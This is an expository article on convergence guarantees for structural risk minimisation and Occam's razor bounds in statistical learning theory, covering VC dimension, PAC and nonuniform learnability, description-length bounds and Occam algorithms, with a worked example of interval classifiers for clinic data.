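# Convergence guarantees for Occam's razor and structural risk minimisation

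## The question, the terms and three meanings of convergence

Structural risk minimisation (SRM) is a method for learning a prediction rule from examples. It comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well a rule learned from past cases will do on new ones. SRM scores each candidate rule by the share of the examples it gets wrong, plus a penalty for the complexity of the family it comes from, and picks the rule with the lowest score. Because of that penalty, writers on machine learning often connect the theorems behind SRM with Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) write in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a special case of SRM gives the razor a formal justification.

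The theorems concern convergence, meaning whether and how fast the error rate of the chosen rule approaches the lowest possible. Whether a finite sample is enough for this depends on what "the lowest possible" refers to. An example with points on a line shows why.

### Points on a line

Suppose a clinic records a measurement for each patient, scaled to a number x between 0 and 1, and a label y, which is 1 if the patient turned out to have a certain disease and 0 if not. The clinic wants to use n such records to find a rule that predicts the next patient's label. A simple rule predicts 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it. A more flexible rule may use two intervals, or ten. Let H_j be the set of all rules that predict 1 on a union of at most j intervals and 0 elsewhere. Learning theorists call such a set a hypothesis class, and each rule in it a hypothesis, predictor or classifier. *A Probabilistic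 Theory of Pattern Recognition* (Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, 1996) uses these classes to illustrate structural risk minimisation (SRM).

Extra intervals never make the fit to the sample worse, and eventually they make it perfect. When the n points are sorted by x, their labels contain at most (n + 1)/2 unbroken runs of 1s. Placing one interval around each run therefore reproduces every label, provided no two patients share the same x but differ in y. Someone who judged by fit alone would always be willing to add intervals until the fit was perfect.

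Explaining what goes wrong requires two error rates. The empirical risk L_S(h) of a predictor h is the share of the n examples in the sample S that h gets wrong. The true risk L(h) is the probability that h errs on a new example from the same source. The clinic wants a low true risk but can compute only the empirical risk.

The theory assumes that "the same source" is one fixed but unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y), and that the training examples and all future cases are independent draws from it. Statisticians call such draws "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed. Devroye and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption indeed". Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, reports that specialists disagree over how often it is realistic, and points out that a shift in the distribution between training and use undermines the definition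 of true risk. The theory assumes nothing else about the distribution. The labels may be noisy, so that two patients with the same x can have different labels, and then even the best possible predictor makes mistakes. The lowest true risk that any predictor could have on the given distribution is the Bayes risk, written L*. A predictor that reaches it predicts 1 wherever the label 1 has a probability above one half.

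Suppose x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the label is 1 with probability 0.9 if x lies between 0.1 and 0.3 or between 0.6 and 0.7, and with probability 0.1 everywhere else. The best predictor predicts 1 exactly on those two intervals and errs one time in ten, so L* = 0.10. Now consider a rule that predicts 1 only within a tiny interval around each positive example in the sample. Its empirical risk is zero. On a new patient it almost always predicts 0, so its probability of error is about the probability that the label is 1, which is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. Devroye and colleagues describe the same failure, called overfitting, in general form, with a classifier that repeats the stored label at every training point and answers 0 elsewhere.

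### Choosing by fit, and choosing by fit plus a penalty

The simplest way to use a sample is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which fixes a class of predictors and chooses one with the lowest empirical risk. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presents this as substituting the empirical risk for the true risk, which we can't minimise directly because we don't know the distribution. With one or two intervals and a thousand patients, we can reasonably expect the two risks to be close. With five hundred intervals we can't, because ERM may then choose the rule made of minute intervals.

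Occam's razor here is advice about how to proceed, not a claim that the world is simple. Sterkenburg separates two forms of the advice. One is to keep the hypothesis class simple, which in the interval problem means settling on a small j before looking at the data. The other is to trade fit for simplicity during learning, so that every j stays available but a rule with more intervals is chosen only if it fits sufficiently better.

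SRM is a precise version of that trade. The user first chooses a structure, which is a sequence of classes H_1, H_2, and so on, each with a weight that expresses how much the user favours it. In Vapnik's description the classes are nested, each inside the next. The user finds the lowest empirical risk within each class, adds a penalty that grows with the capacity of the class (roughly, its flexibility, which a later paragraph makes exact) and shrinks as the sample grows, and picks the class with the smallest sum, which Vapnik calls the "guaranteed risk". From each class to the next, the empirical risk falls and the penalty rises, so the sum is lowest at an intermediate class. The user must fix the structure before seeing the data. Otherwise the user could wait for the sample, find a complicated predictor that fits it perfectly, and make that predictor the first class in the sequence.

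Devroye and colleagues trace the method to work that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published in 1974, and to Vapnik's 1982 book. It grew out of Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 results on when empirical risks approximate true ones. By 1991 Vapnik was applying it to neural networks, with structures based on the number of hidden units, a limit on the size of the weights, or the way the input is smoothed. On handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, a five-layer network trained by ERM erred on 5.1% of test cases. Two training methods based on SRM lowered the same architecture's error to 4.1% and 3.95%, compared with about 2.5% for people. These results do not show how close the network came to the best achievable error, because nobody knows the Bayes risk for handwritten digits.

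The convergence theorems assume that one can find the minimiser, and they don't account for the computation this takes. For intervals, a brute-force search over all possible boundaries is already infeasible at around twenty data points, although Devroye and colleagues point to a fast algorithm for this problem. Other structures may have no such algorithm.

### Three things "the lowest true risk" can mean

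In the clinic's problem there are at least three numbers one might hope to reach.

One is the lowest true risk in a single fixed class. Among rules with one interval, the best covers 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves out the smaller region from 0.6 to 0.7. In that region, which is a tenth of the line, it guesses wrong with probability 0.9 instead of 0.1, so its true risk is 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18.

Another is the lowest true risk in the superclass, the union of all the classes in the structure. Here the superclass is the set of all rules with a finite number of intervals, and its lowest true risk is 0.10.

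The Bayes risk is the lowest risk over all predictors. It is also 0.10 here, but only because two intervals describe the disease correctly. Suppose the clinic also recorded a second measurement, unrelated to x, and that the label depended on this measurement alone and was 1 in exactly half of all patients. Every union of intervals on x would then err half the time, so the lowest risk in the superclass would be 0.5. A predictor that used the second measurement would never err, so the Bayes risk would be 0.

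Even when the superclass contains classifiers with risk arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk, it may contain no best one. For example, if the true label switches at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, ten intervals do well and a hundred do better, but no finite number classifies every point correctly. The "lowest" risk therefore has to mean a limit that the classes approach.

The gap between a chosen predictor ĥ and the Bayes risk splits accordingly into two parts. For a predictor chosen from H_k,

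L(ĥ) − L* = [L(ĥ) − lowest true risk in H_k] + [lowest true risk in H_k − L*].

The first bracket is the estimation error, the cost of having only a sample from which to find the best member of the class. The second is the approximation error, the cost of having restricted oneself to that class at all. (Sterkenburg, like some other authors, does not subtract L* and counts the whole lowest risk in the class as approximation error.)

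Suppose ERM in H_1 returns the interval from 0.12 to 0.33. Its predictions differ from the best possible ones on a total length of 0.05 at the edges and on the missing region of length 0.1. Each unit of length adds 0.8 to the true risk, which is therefore 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.22. The approximation error is 0.08 and the estimation error is 0.04. Suppose ERM in H_2 finds both regions and misplaces the boundaries by 0.05 in total. Its true risk is 0.14, with no approximation error and an estimation error of 0.04. With ten intervals, ERM would use the extra eight to fit stray 1s and stray 0s. If its predictions were wrong on a fifth of the line, its true risk would be 0.26, and all of the excess would be estimation error. It would do worse than the single interval, even though a single interval cannot represent the best classifier.

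The clinic cannot observe any of these true risks. Theory can bound the estimation error from the sample size and the richness of the class, without knowing the distribution. It cannot bound the approximation error this way, because that error depends on how well the class suits the problem, and this difference explains most of what can and cannot be proved.

### Capacity and uniform convergence

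The relevant kind of richness is the ability to fit any labels. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some predictor in the class produces that assignment. The class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinite if it shatters sets of every size.

Single intervals shatter any two points on the line, since an interval can cover both, either one, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. So H_1 has VC dimension 2. Similarly, H_j has VC dimension 2j. In any labelling of 2j points, the 1s form at most j separate runs, which j intervals can cover. With 2j + 1 points, the alternating labelling 1, 0, 1, ..., 1 has j + 1 runs of 1s, which j intervals cannot cover without including a 0. The superclass of all finite unions therefore has infinite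 VC dimension.

VC dimension does not in general equal the number of parameters, although for intervals it equals the number of endpoints one is free to set. Classifiers that predict 1 where sin(αx) is positive have only one parameter, α, but the class has infinite VC dimension, because for any n one can place n points so that every labelling of them is produced by some α.

VC dimension matters because of its link to a property called uniform convergence. For one predictor chosen in advance, the law of large numbers already ensures that the empirical risk settles near the true risk. It does not cover a predictor that someone picked because it did well on the sample, since among many candidates a few will do well by luck. A class has uniform convergence if, for every error margin ε and every allowed failure probability δ, there is a sample size beyond which, whatever the distribution, with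 probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ ε for every h in the class at once.

ERM is then safe. If ĥ has the lowest empirical risk and h is any other member of the class, then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + ε ≤ L_S(h) + ε ≤ L(h) + 2ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because ĥ fits the sample at least as well as h. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

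The theorem requires a measurability condition that textbooks often do not emphasise. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, construct a class with VC dimension 1 and a learning rule that always returns a member of the class with zero empirical risk. For a suitable distribution, the rule's true risk is nevertheless 1 at every sample size on essentially all samples. Earlier examples of this kind relied on an extra axiom of set theory, the continuum hypothesis, which this one does not need. The class violates the measurability condition, which the interval classes satisfy, so the example shows that the theorem needs the condition but does not affect ordinary uses of it.

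### What the sample size may depend on

There are three standard notions of successful learning, and one sentence with a blank in it covers them all:

*For every ε, δ and h, there is a sample size N such that, with N or more examples, the learning rule returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a predictor ĥ with L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + ε.*

Here h ranges over the predictors with which the rule has to compete. The notions differ in what N may depend on.

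| Notion | N may depend on | Predictors on the line for which it is attainable |
|---|---|---|
| PAC learnable | ε, δ | all rules with at most j intervals, for one fixed j |
| Nonuniformly learnable | ε, δ, h | all rules with finitely many intervals |
| Universally consistent | ε, δ, h, the distribution | all predictors |

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. In the form used here, which Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call agnostic, the class need not contain a perfect predictor. The notion is useful because one can calculate N before collecting any data, so the clinic can decide how many patients to recruit.

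Nonuniform learnability lets N depend on the competitor. Matching the best rule with three intervals might take thousands of patients, and matching a particular rule with three hundred intervals many more, but for each competitor the number is the same under every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that a class is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of PAC learnable classes, which is the kind of superclass SRM works with. However, the clinic does not know which competitor is best, so it does not know which N applies.

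Universal consistency lets N depend on the distribution as well. In the usual definition the competitors are all predictors, so the true risk must tend to the Bayes risk for every distribution, but at no guaranteed rate. Since the clinic does not know its own distribution, it cannot tell from consistency alone whether getting close to the Bayes risk would take a thousand patients or an unattainable number.

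These notions of convergence differ in strength. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026), which sets out the same ordering, studies a harder setting in which the learner sees only examples with label 1 and must answer with a member of the class. In that setting, it gives a class of VC dimension 1 for which consistency is attainable but nonuniform learnability is not. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) gives a starker contrast for predictions scored by squared error. For one countable class, the worst-case gap to the best predictor stays at 1/4 at every sample size, which is no better than ignoring the data and always answering 1/2. On each fixed distribution, however, the gap shrinks nearly exponentially fast, with constants that depend on the distribution. Both results can hold because the worst distribution may change with the sample size,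 while the second result keeps the distribution fixed as the sample grows.

In the interval problem, too, finite unions of intervals can approximate any predictor on the line as closely as one likes under any distribution, so the lowest risk in the superclass always equals the Bayes risk L*. For each finite union, SRM competes with it at a sample size that does not depend on the distribution. But the sample size at which SRM comes within ε of L* can't be predicted without knowing the distribution, because the number of intervals needed to get that close depends on the distribution and has no upper limit.

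Whether theory guarantees the lowest true risk from a finite sample depends on the target. For the best predictor in one class of finite VC dimension, the guarantee exists and the required sample size is known in advance. For the best predictor in a superclass of infinite VC dimension, SRM provably comes close, but the error term depends on which class in the structure contains that predictor, which is not known beforehand. For the Bayes risk, no such guarantee is possible without assumptions about the distribution, because for any learning rule and any fixed sample size there are distributions on which the rule's risk remains far from L*.

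## Finite-sample bounds for a fixed class and for short descriptions

The guarantee for a single fixed class is easiest to prove when the class is finite, because the proof then needs only Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. A small change to the union bound step gives a bound that favours predictors with short descriptions, which is one of the results that writers call a proof of Occam's razor.

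### One predictor, then many

Take a single predictor h that the clinic fixed before it collected any records. Each of the n patients is then like a toss of a coin that lands on "error" with probability L(h), and L_S(h) is the share of tosses that did so. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from its expected value:

P(|L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The bound holds at every sample size and for every distribution. With n = 1,000 patients and ε = 0.05, its right-hand side is 0.013. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)), which is 0.043 for the same n and δ = 0.05.

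Risk bounds from a held-out test set use this inequality or a sharper form of it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends using the exact binomial distribution instead. For a weather rule that errs on 38 of 100 test days, Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0.26 to 0.50 for the true risk, and the exact calculation gives 0.30 to 0.47. However, the learner cannot train on the test examples. Langford points out that for some natural problems, adding them to the training data would lower the true risk from 0.5 to 0.

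To bound the risk of a predictor from the same data that selected it, one has to cover every predictor that the data might have selected. Suppose the class contains N of them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each predictor has a gap larger than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²), so

P(some h in the class has |L_S(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2N exp(−2nε²).

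Setting the right-hand side equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

|L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n).

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. Suppose the clinic allows interval endpoints only at multiples of 0.01, so each class is finite. For 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the margins are as follows.

| Rules the clinic may choose from | N | Margin |
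|---|---|---|
| one rule fixed in advance | 1 | 0.043 |
| at most one interval | 5,051 | 0.078 |
| at most two intervals | about 4.1 million | 0.097 |
| at most ten intervals | about 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.161 |

Four times as many patients would halve every margin in the table.

Real-valued endpoints make the class infinite, but a computer stores them with finite precision. *Understanding Machine Learning* uses this to make a rough estimate. If d parameters take 64 bits each, the class has at most 2^(64d) members, and (128d + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε² examples suffice for ERM to come within ε of the best. For one interval and ε = 0.1, that is about 26,000 patients. This figure depends on how the machine stores numbers, which is a reason to want a better measure of the class than the number of its members.

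### What the bound certifies about ERM

As the previous section showed, if the empirical and true risk of every predictor in the class differ by at most ε, the true risk of ERM's choice, ĥ, is within 2ε of the best in the class. The factor of two arises because the sample can make ĥ look better than it is by up to ε and also make the best predictor in the class, h*, look worse than it is by up to ε.

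The allowance for h* can be smaller, though, because h* depends on the distribution and not on the sample, so the margin for a single predictor is enough. Only ĥ needs the margin for the whole class. For single intervals and 1,000 patients, this lowers the bound on the excess risk from 0.156 to 0.078 + 0.043 = 0.121.

Suppose now that the clinic has 10,000 patients, for whom the two margins are 0.025 and 0.014, and that the best-fitting single interval errs on 18% of them. With probability at least 0.95, the following hold together:

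- the true risk of the chosen interval is at most 0.18 + 0.025 = 0.205;
- the best interval in the class has a true risk of at least 0.18 − 0.014 = 0.166, because its empirical risk cannot be below 0.18;
- the chosen interval is therefore within 0.04 of the best one.

The bound covers the chosen predictor's risk and the gap between that risk and the lowest in the class, but not the gap to the Bayes risk. In the clinic's problem, the best single interval has a true risk of 0.18 and the Bayes risk is 0.10. The clinic would see much the same numbers if the Bayes risk were also 0.18 and no predictor could beat the best single interval. Sterkenburg calls such guarantees model-relative, meaning that they compare a predictor only with others in the class the user chose.

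### From counting predictors to VC dimension

When the endpoints can be any real numbers, N is infinite, so the union bound over predictors gives no useful guarantee. But the predictors can label any finite set of points in only finitely many ways. Single intervals can label 1,000 points in about 500,000 of the 2^1000 possible ways.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis turned this into a proof by imagining a second sample of the same size. If some predictor's true risk is far from its empirical risk, then its error rates on the two samples probably differ too, and that difference depends only on how it labels 2n points. One can therefore apply the union bound to labellings instead of predictors. A class of VC dimension d labels m points in at most (em/d)^d ways once m is at least d, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This number grows polynomially with m, whereas 2^m grows exponentially. Its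 logarithm, about d ln(m/d), takes the place of ln N, and the largest gap in the class is then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of the order of

√((d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

A finer argument called chaining removes the factor ln(n/d). Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, credit it to Michel Talagrand's 1994 work. The improved bound shows that ERM comes within ε of the best in the class with a sample of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so for a fixed δ the excess risk shrinks like √(d/n).

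The fundamental theorem of statistical learning extends the equivalence between uniform convergence and finite VC dimension to PAC learnability. For predictors with two possible labels, and under the measurability condition of the previous section, a class has both properties exactly when ERM is a successful PAC learner for it, and exactly when some learning rule is. *Understanding Machine Learning* notes that the equivalence fails for more general learning problems, where learning can succeed without uniform convergence.

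*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives a short argument that a finite VC dimension is necessary. Suppose the class shatters d equally likely points and a learning rule sees n < d examples. At least d − n points remain unseen, and for every way of labelling them the class contains a predictor that fits both those labels and the sample. Half of these predictors disagree with the rule's prediction at any given unseen point. The rule's average error is therefore at least (d − n)/2d when some member of the class supplies the labels. If the VC dimension is infinite, we can choose d = 2n for every n, which makes this bound 1/4 at every sample size.

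Adding noise to the same d points shows that the rate √(d/n) cannot be improved either. Suppose the label at each point is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ or 1/2 − γ, with the direction unknown. A learning rule gets about n/d labels per point, and it needs on the order of 1/γ² labels to tell the two directions apart. If γ is about √(d/n), the rule will get the direction wrong at a constant fraction of the points, and each mistake raises the probability of error at that point by 2γ. The excess risk is then of order √(d/n) for any rule. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) states that ERM's sample size is optimal even compared with rules that may return a predictor from outside the class.

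This optimality is in terms of d and n alone. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024) let the bound also depend on τ, the true risk of the best predictor in the class, in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*. ERM and every other rule that must output a member of the class then fall short of the optimum by a factor of √(ln(1/τ)). They construct a rule that is optimal for nearly all values of τ, though the gain is small unless τ is tiny.

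The slow rate can occur even when labels have no noise. Ben-David and colleagues study noise-free labels that no member of the class need reproduce. The sample size required depends on the number of points at which two members of the class can disagree. If that number has no limit, as for intervals on the line, any rule still needs a sample of order 1/ε². If it is at most K, a rule that combines ERM with memorising the sample needs only about K^(1/3)/ε examples for a given VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors. For the clinic, noise-free labels would not help by themselves, but they would help if the class also contained a perfect predictor, which the compression theorem below assumes.

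### Predictors with short descriptions

The union bound above gives each of the N predictors an equal share, δ/N, of the allowed failure probability, but the shares can differ. With unequal shares, there can even be infinitely many predictors, provided that one can list them and that the shares add up to no more than δ.

Codes are a convenient source of shares. Suppose each predictor is written as a string of bits, and no predictor's string is the beginning of another's. Such a code is called prefix-free. A predictor whose string has b bits gets the weight 2^−b. These weights sum to at most 1. If we toss a fair coin and write down 0s and 1s until they spell out one of the strings, the chance of ending at a particular string of b bits is 2^−b. The tosses can end at only one string, so these chances add up to at most 1.

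A bound on the true risk needs only one side of Hoeffding's inequality, P(L(h) > L_S(h) + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²). For a predictor with b bits, choose ε so that the right-hand side equals δ · 2^−b:

2nε² = b ln 2 + ln(1/δ).

The failure probabilities of all predictors now sum to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the code satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

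Langford calls a general version of this, with arbitrary weights and exact binomial probabilities, the Occam's razor bound. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is

| Length b in bits | Added to the empirical risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 |

A predictor of 100 bits that errs on 5% of the sample has a true risk of at most 0.11. For a predictor of 10,000 bits the bound is uninformative, because even with a perfect fit it allows a true risk above one half, the risk of tossing a coin. This happens whenever b exceeds about 0.72n. Storing arbitrary labels takes one bit for every label in the sample, so a predictor that does this is well above the threshold.

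In the interval problem, the clinic could describe a rule with j intervals by writing j ones followed by a zero, then using 7 bits to give each endpoint as one of 128 positions. The description takes 15j + 1 bits. With 10,000 patients, the penalty in the bound is 0.035 for a rule with two intervals and 0.073 for a rule with ten, so the ten-interval rule needs a training error about four percentage points lower to get an equally good bound.

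The proof uses only one property of the code, that its weights sum to at most 1, so it does not depend on what the strings describe. Suppose the clinic's director has a hunch about one rule with ten intervals and gives it the single-bit string 0, while all the other rules keep their old strings with a 1 in front. The new code is also prefix-free. The penalty is now 0.014 for the director's rule and 0.035 for every rule with two intervals. Both codes give valid bounds, but they favour different rules. Some rules must have long strings, since a prefix-free code has at most 2^b strings of b bits or fewer, but the user chooses which rules those are, so the theorem does not single out one notion of simplicity. A later section takes up the philosophical question of whether code length should count as simplicity at all.

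As with any structure, the user must fix the code before seeing the data. If the clinic gave the one-bit string, after seeing 1,000 records, to the rule with a tiny interval around every positive case, the formula would put that rule's true risk at no more than 0.043, when it is about 0.34. Langford writes "prior" in quotation marks for the weights because they must be chosen before seeing the data but need not express anyone's beliefs.

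Langford proves that the bound is sometimes nearly exact. For any weights on finitely many predictors, one can build a problem in which each input consists of independent noisy copies of the label and each predictor reports one copy. On this problem, the risk of the predictor with the lowest empirical risk reaches or exceeds the bound with probability at least δ − δ², and the theorem permits at most δ. No bound that uses only n, δ, the weight and the empirical risk can therefore be much tighter. Other information can allow a much tighter bound. For instance, if all the predictors in the code were identical, the margin for a single predictor would apply to all of them.

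The bound can be informative on real data. Langford encoded each learned classifier by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made in producing it, and compared the resulting bounds with those from holding out 20% of the examples. On a collection of standard data sets, the description-length bounds were always below the trivial value, and on some of the smaller sets they were tighter than the held-out bounds.

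The description-length bound limits the true risk of whichever predictor the user chooses. If the user chooses the predictor with the lowest bound, then with high probability its true risk exceeds that of any other predictor in the code by at most a term that depends on the other predictor's description length. This is already a form of SRM in which each class contains one predictor. Assigning the weights to whole classes gives the general method.

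### Compressing the sample

All the bounds so far allow noisy labels. An older theorem assumes perfect labels and derives learning from data compression. In *Occam's razor* (1987), Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth proved that if a polynomial-time method can find, for any sequence of observations, a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with all of them, then there is a learning algorithm in the sense Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. Valiant's definition of PAC learning differs from the one in the previous section by requiring the algorithm to be fast and the labels to come from a target rule inside the class, so that some member of the class has a true risk of zero.

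Kearns and Vazirani (1994) make "nearly shortest" precise in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. Suppose p yes/no variables describe each example and s bits describe the target rule. An Occam algorithm returns a hypothesis that gets all n examples right and whose description has at most (ps)^a · n^β bits, where a and β are constants and β < 1. It need not find the shortest hypothesis, which is often too hard to compute. Because β < 1, far fewer than n bits reproduce the n labels in a large sample. A table of the whole sample takes p + 1 bits per example, which corresponds to β = 1, and Kearns and Vazirani would not expect such a table to predict anything.

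The proof is another union bound. A hypothesis with true risk above ε gets all n random examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn). If the description has at most B bits, there are about 2^B hypotheses the algorithm could return, so the probability that any with risk above ε fits all the examples is at most about 2^B · e^(−εn). Since B grows like n^β and εn grows like n, this bound tends to zero as n grows. The number of examples needed depends heavily on β. With ε = δ = 0.05 and (ps)^a = 10, about 19,000 examples are enough if β = 1/2, but the same calculation gives more than 10²¹ if β = 0.9.

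An example from the same chapter shows how compression can reduce the sample size needed. Suppose the clinic asks each patient 1,000 yes/no questions, and the disease is present exactly when five of the answers take particular values. Counting rules of every length, there are 3^1000 possibilities, since each question can require a yes, require a no, or be irrelevant. For ε = δ = 0.05, about 22,000 patients are enough if we choose any rule that fits the sample. A better procedure first discards every condition that some sick patient violates. It then repeatedly picks the remaining condition that rules out the most healthy patients not yet ruled out, and stops when every healthy patient is ruled out. With n patients, it picks at most 5 ln n conditions, rounded up. There are far fewer rules of that length, so about 7,000 patients are enough.

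In the 1989 paper, Blumer and colleagues replaced the length in bits with the VC dimension of the set of hypotheses the algorithm might return, which extends the theorem to real-valued inputs. One of their examples is learning finite unions of intervals. Their algorithm places an interval around every run of 1s, as in the previous section, so it uses the fewest intervals that fit the sample. If the target has two intervals, about 5,100 examples guarantee a true risk of at most 0.05 with probability 0.95.

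In the clinic, where the labels are noisy, this procedure overfits. When a tenth of the labels are wrong, about 900 runs of 1s appear among 10,000 patients, and the number grows in proportion to the sample size. Choosing a different consistent hypothesis would not help, because by Shannon's coding theory, labels that deviate at random from a known rule one time in ten take on average at least 0.47 bits each to encode. The length of any consistent hypothesis therefore grows in proportion to n, and the condition β < 1 fails. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, stresses how strongly the original results depend on perfect examples.

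The theorem's fast rate also depends on the assumption that some rule in the class labels every patient correctly. For single intervals with endpoints at multiples of 0.01, if a perfect interval exists, 231 patients are enough to come within 0.05 of the best error in the class with probability 0.95. Without that assumption, the factor-of-two lemma and the union bound give a sample size of about 9,800. The required sample size grows like 1/ε with the assumption and like 1/ε² without it.

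Board and Pitt (1992), in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, proved that learning also implies compression for classes that are closed under exception lists. In such a class, one can reverse any rule's answers at a finite list of points and quickly obtain another rule in the class whose description is not much longer. Decision trees, Boolean formulas and arbitrary programs all have this property.

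Their construction draws examples at random from the n points in the sample and feeds them to the given learning algorithm, with a small error margin ε. The algorithm's output errs on at most εn of the sample points, and an exception list corrects those errors. If the learner's running time, and with it the length of its output, grows like (1/ε)^k, then setting ε = n^(−1/(k+1)) makes both the output and the exception list grow like n^(k/(k+1)), apart from factors that depend on the size of the examples and the target. The corrected rule therefore compresses the sample. In Board and Pitt's version the length could also depend on δ, which the definition of Blumer and colleagues does not permit. Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, removed that dependence, so the equivalence holds for the original definition.

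*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* describes the equivalence as one between prioritising simple hypotheses and PAC learning in polynomial time, with noiseless, independent samples. The converse is weaker than that wording suggests. One can use any successful learner for such a class to build a second algorithm that compresses the sample, but this doesn't imply that the first learner preferred short hypotheses or had to.

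## What structural risk minimisation guarantees at a given sample size

The general form of structural risk minimisation (SRM) divides the allowed failure probability among whole classes of predictors, so it also covers classes with infinitely many predictors, such as all intervals with real-valued endpoints. It gives two guarantees. The first is an upper bound, computable from the sample, on the chosen predictor's true risk. The second compares the chosen predictor with the best available one, but the user can't calculate this bound.

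### The rule

Let H_1, H_2, ... be classes with finite VC dimensions V_1, V_2, ... Before seeing the data, the user picks weights w_1, w_2, ... that sum to at most 1. Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, mentions w_k = 6/(π²k²) as a typical choice.

For a single class, the previous section gave a margin that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between empirical and true risk exceeds for no predictor in the class. Let p_k be that margin for H_k when the allowed failure probability is w_kδ instead of δ. Up to a constant factor, Sterkenburg gives it as

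p_k ≈ √((V_k + ln(1/w_k) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The weight w_k affects the bound much less than the VC dimension does, because the bound depends on w_k only through its logarithm. Halving w_k adds 0.69 under the square root, less than one extra unit of VC dimension adds.

The failure probabilities w_kδ add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

|L(h) − L_S(h)| ≤ p_k for every k and every h in H_k.

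SRM returns the predictor ĥ that minimises L_S(h) + p_k. If h belongs to several classes, as it does when the classes are nested, p_k is the smallest of their penalties. The search is finite even though there are infinitely many classes. Sutherland describes it as a loop that runs ERM in H_1, then in H_2, and so on, and records the lowest sum so far. The weights must shrink towards zero, so the penalties grow without limit. Once every remaining penalty alone exceeds the lowest sum, no later class can give a lower one, and the loop stops.

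### Deriving the two guarantees

Suppose the displayed inequality holds, and let H_k̂ be the class from which SRM took ĥ. The inequality covers all predictors at once, including one that the data selected, so

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + p_k̂.

This bound can be computed because everything on its right-hand side is known once SRM has run. It holds for any distribution, and its right-hand side is exactly the quantity that SRM minimises.

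For the comparison with the best predictor, take any class H_k and any h in it. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + p_k̂, by the computable bound;

L_S(ĥ) + p_k̂ ≤ L_S(h) + p_k, because ĥ has the lowest penalised risk;

L_S(h) + p_k ≤ L(h) + 2p_k, by the displayed inequality applied to h.

Chaining the three lines gives L(ĥ) ≤ L(h) + 2p_k. This holds for every h in H_k, so L(h) can be as low as the class allows, and it holds for every k. Subtracting the Bayes risk from both sides gives

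L(ĥ) − L* ≤ inf over k of (2p_k + lowest true risk in H_k − L*).

The infimum is the lowest value over all classes, or the limit the values approach if there is no lowest. The argument is the same as for ERM, except that the margin differs from class to class. As with ERM, the last step can be tightened. Sutherland applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single fixed competitor h, which replaces the second p_k with a margin that does not depend on the class.

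Devroye and colleagues state the result for the expected risk. For some universal constant c,

E[L(ĥ)] − L* ≤ inf over k of (c√(V_k log n / n) + lowest true risk in H_k − L*).

An inequality of this form is called an oracle inequality, after an imaginary adviser who knows which class is best for the given distribution. The first term is an upper bound on the estimation error and grows with k. The second is the approximation error, which usually falls as k grows. SRM does about as well as if the adviser had chosen the class that balances the two.

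The guarantee for SRM is only slightly weaker than the one for ERM run in the right class from the start. Sutherland compares the two, using the weights 6/(π²k²) for SRM. For predictors with risks between 0 and 1, they differ by at most about √(ln k / n), where k is the position of the right class in the sequence and n is the sample size. With 10,000 patients, that is 0.015 if the right class is the tenth and 0.026 if it is the thousandth. For a rich class, most of the bound on excess risk comes from the VC dimension, which also enters the bound for ERM.

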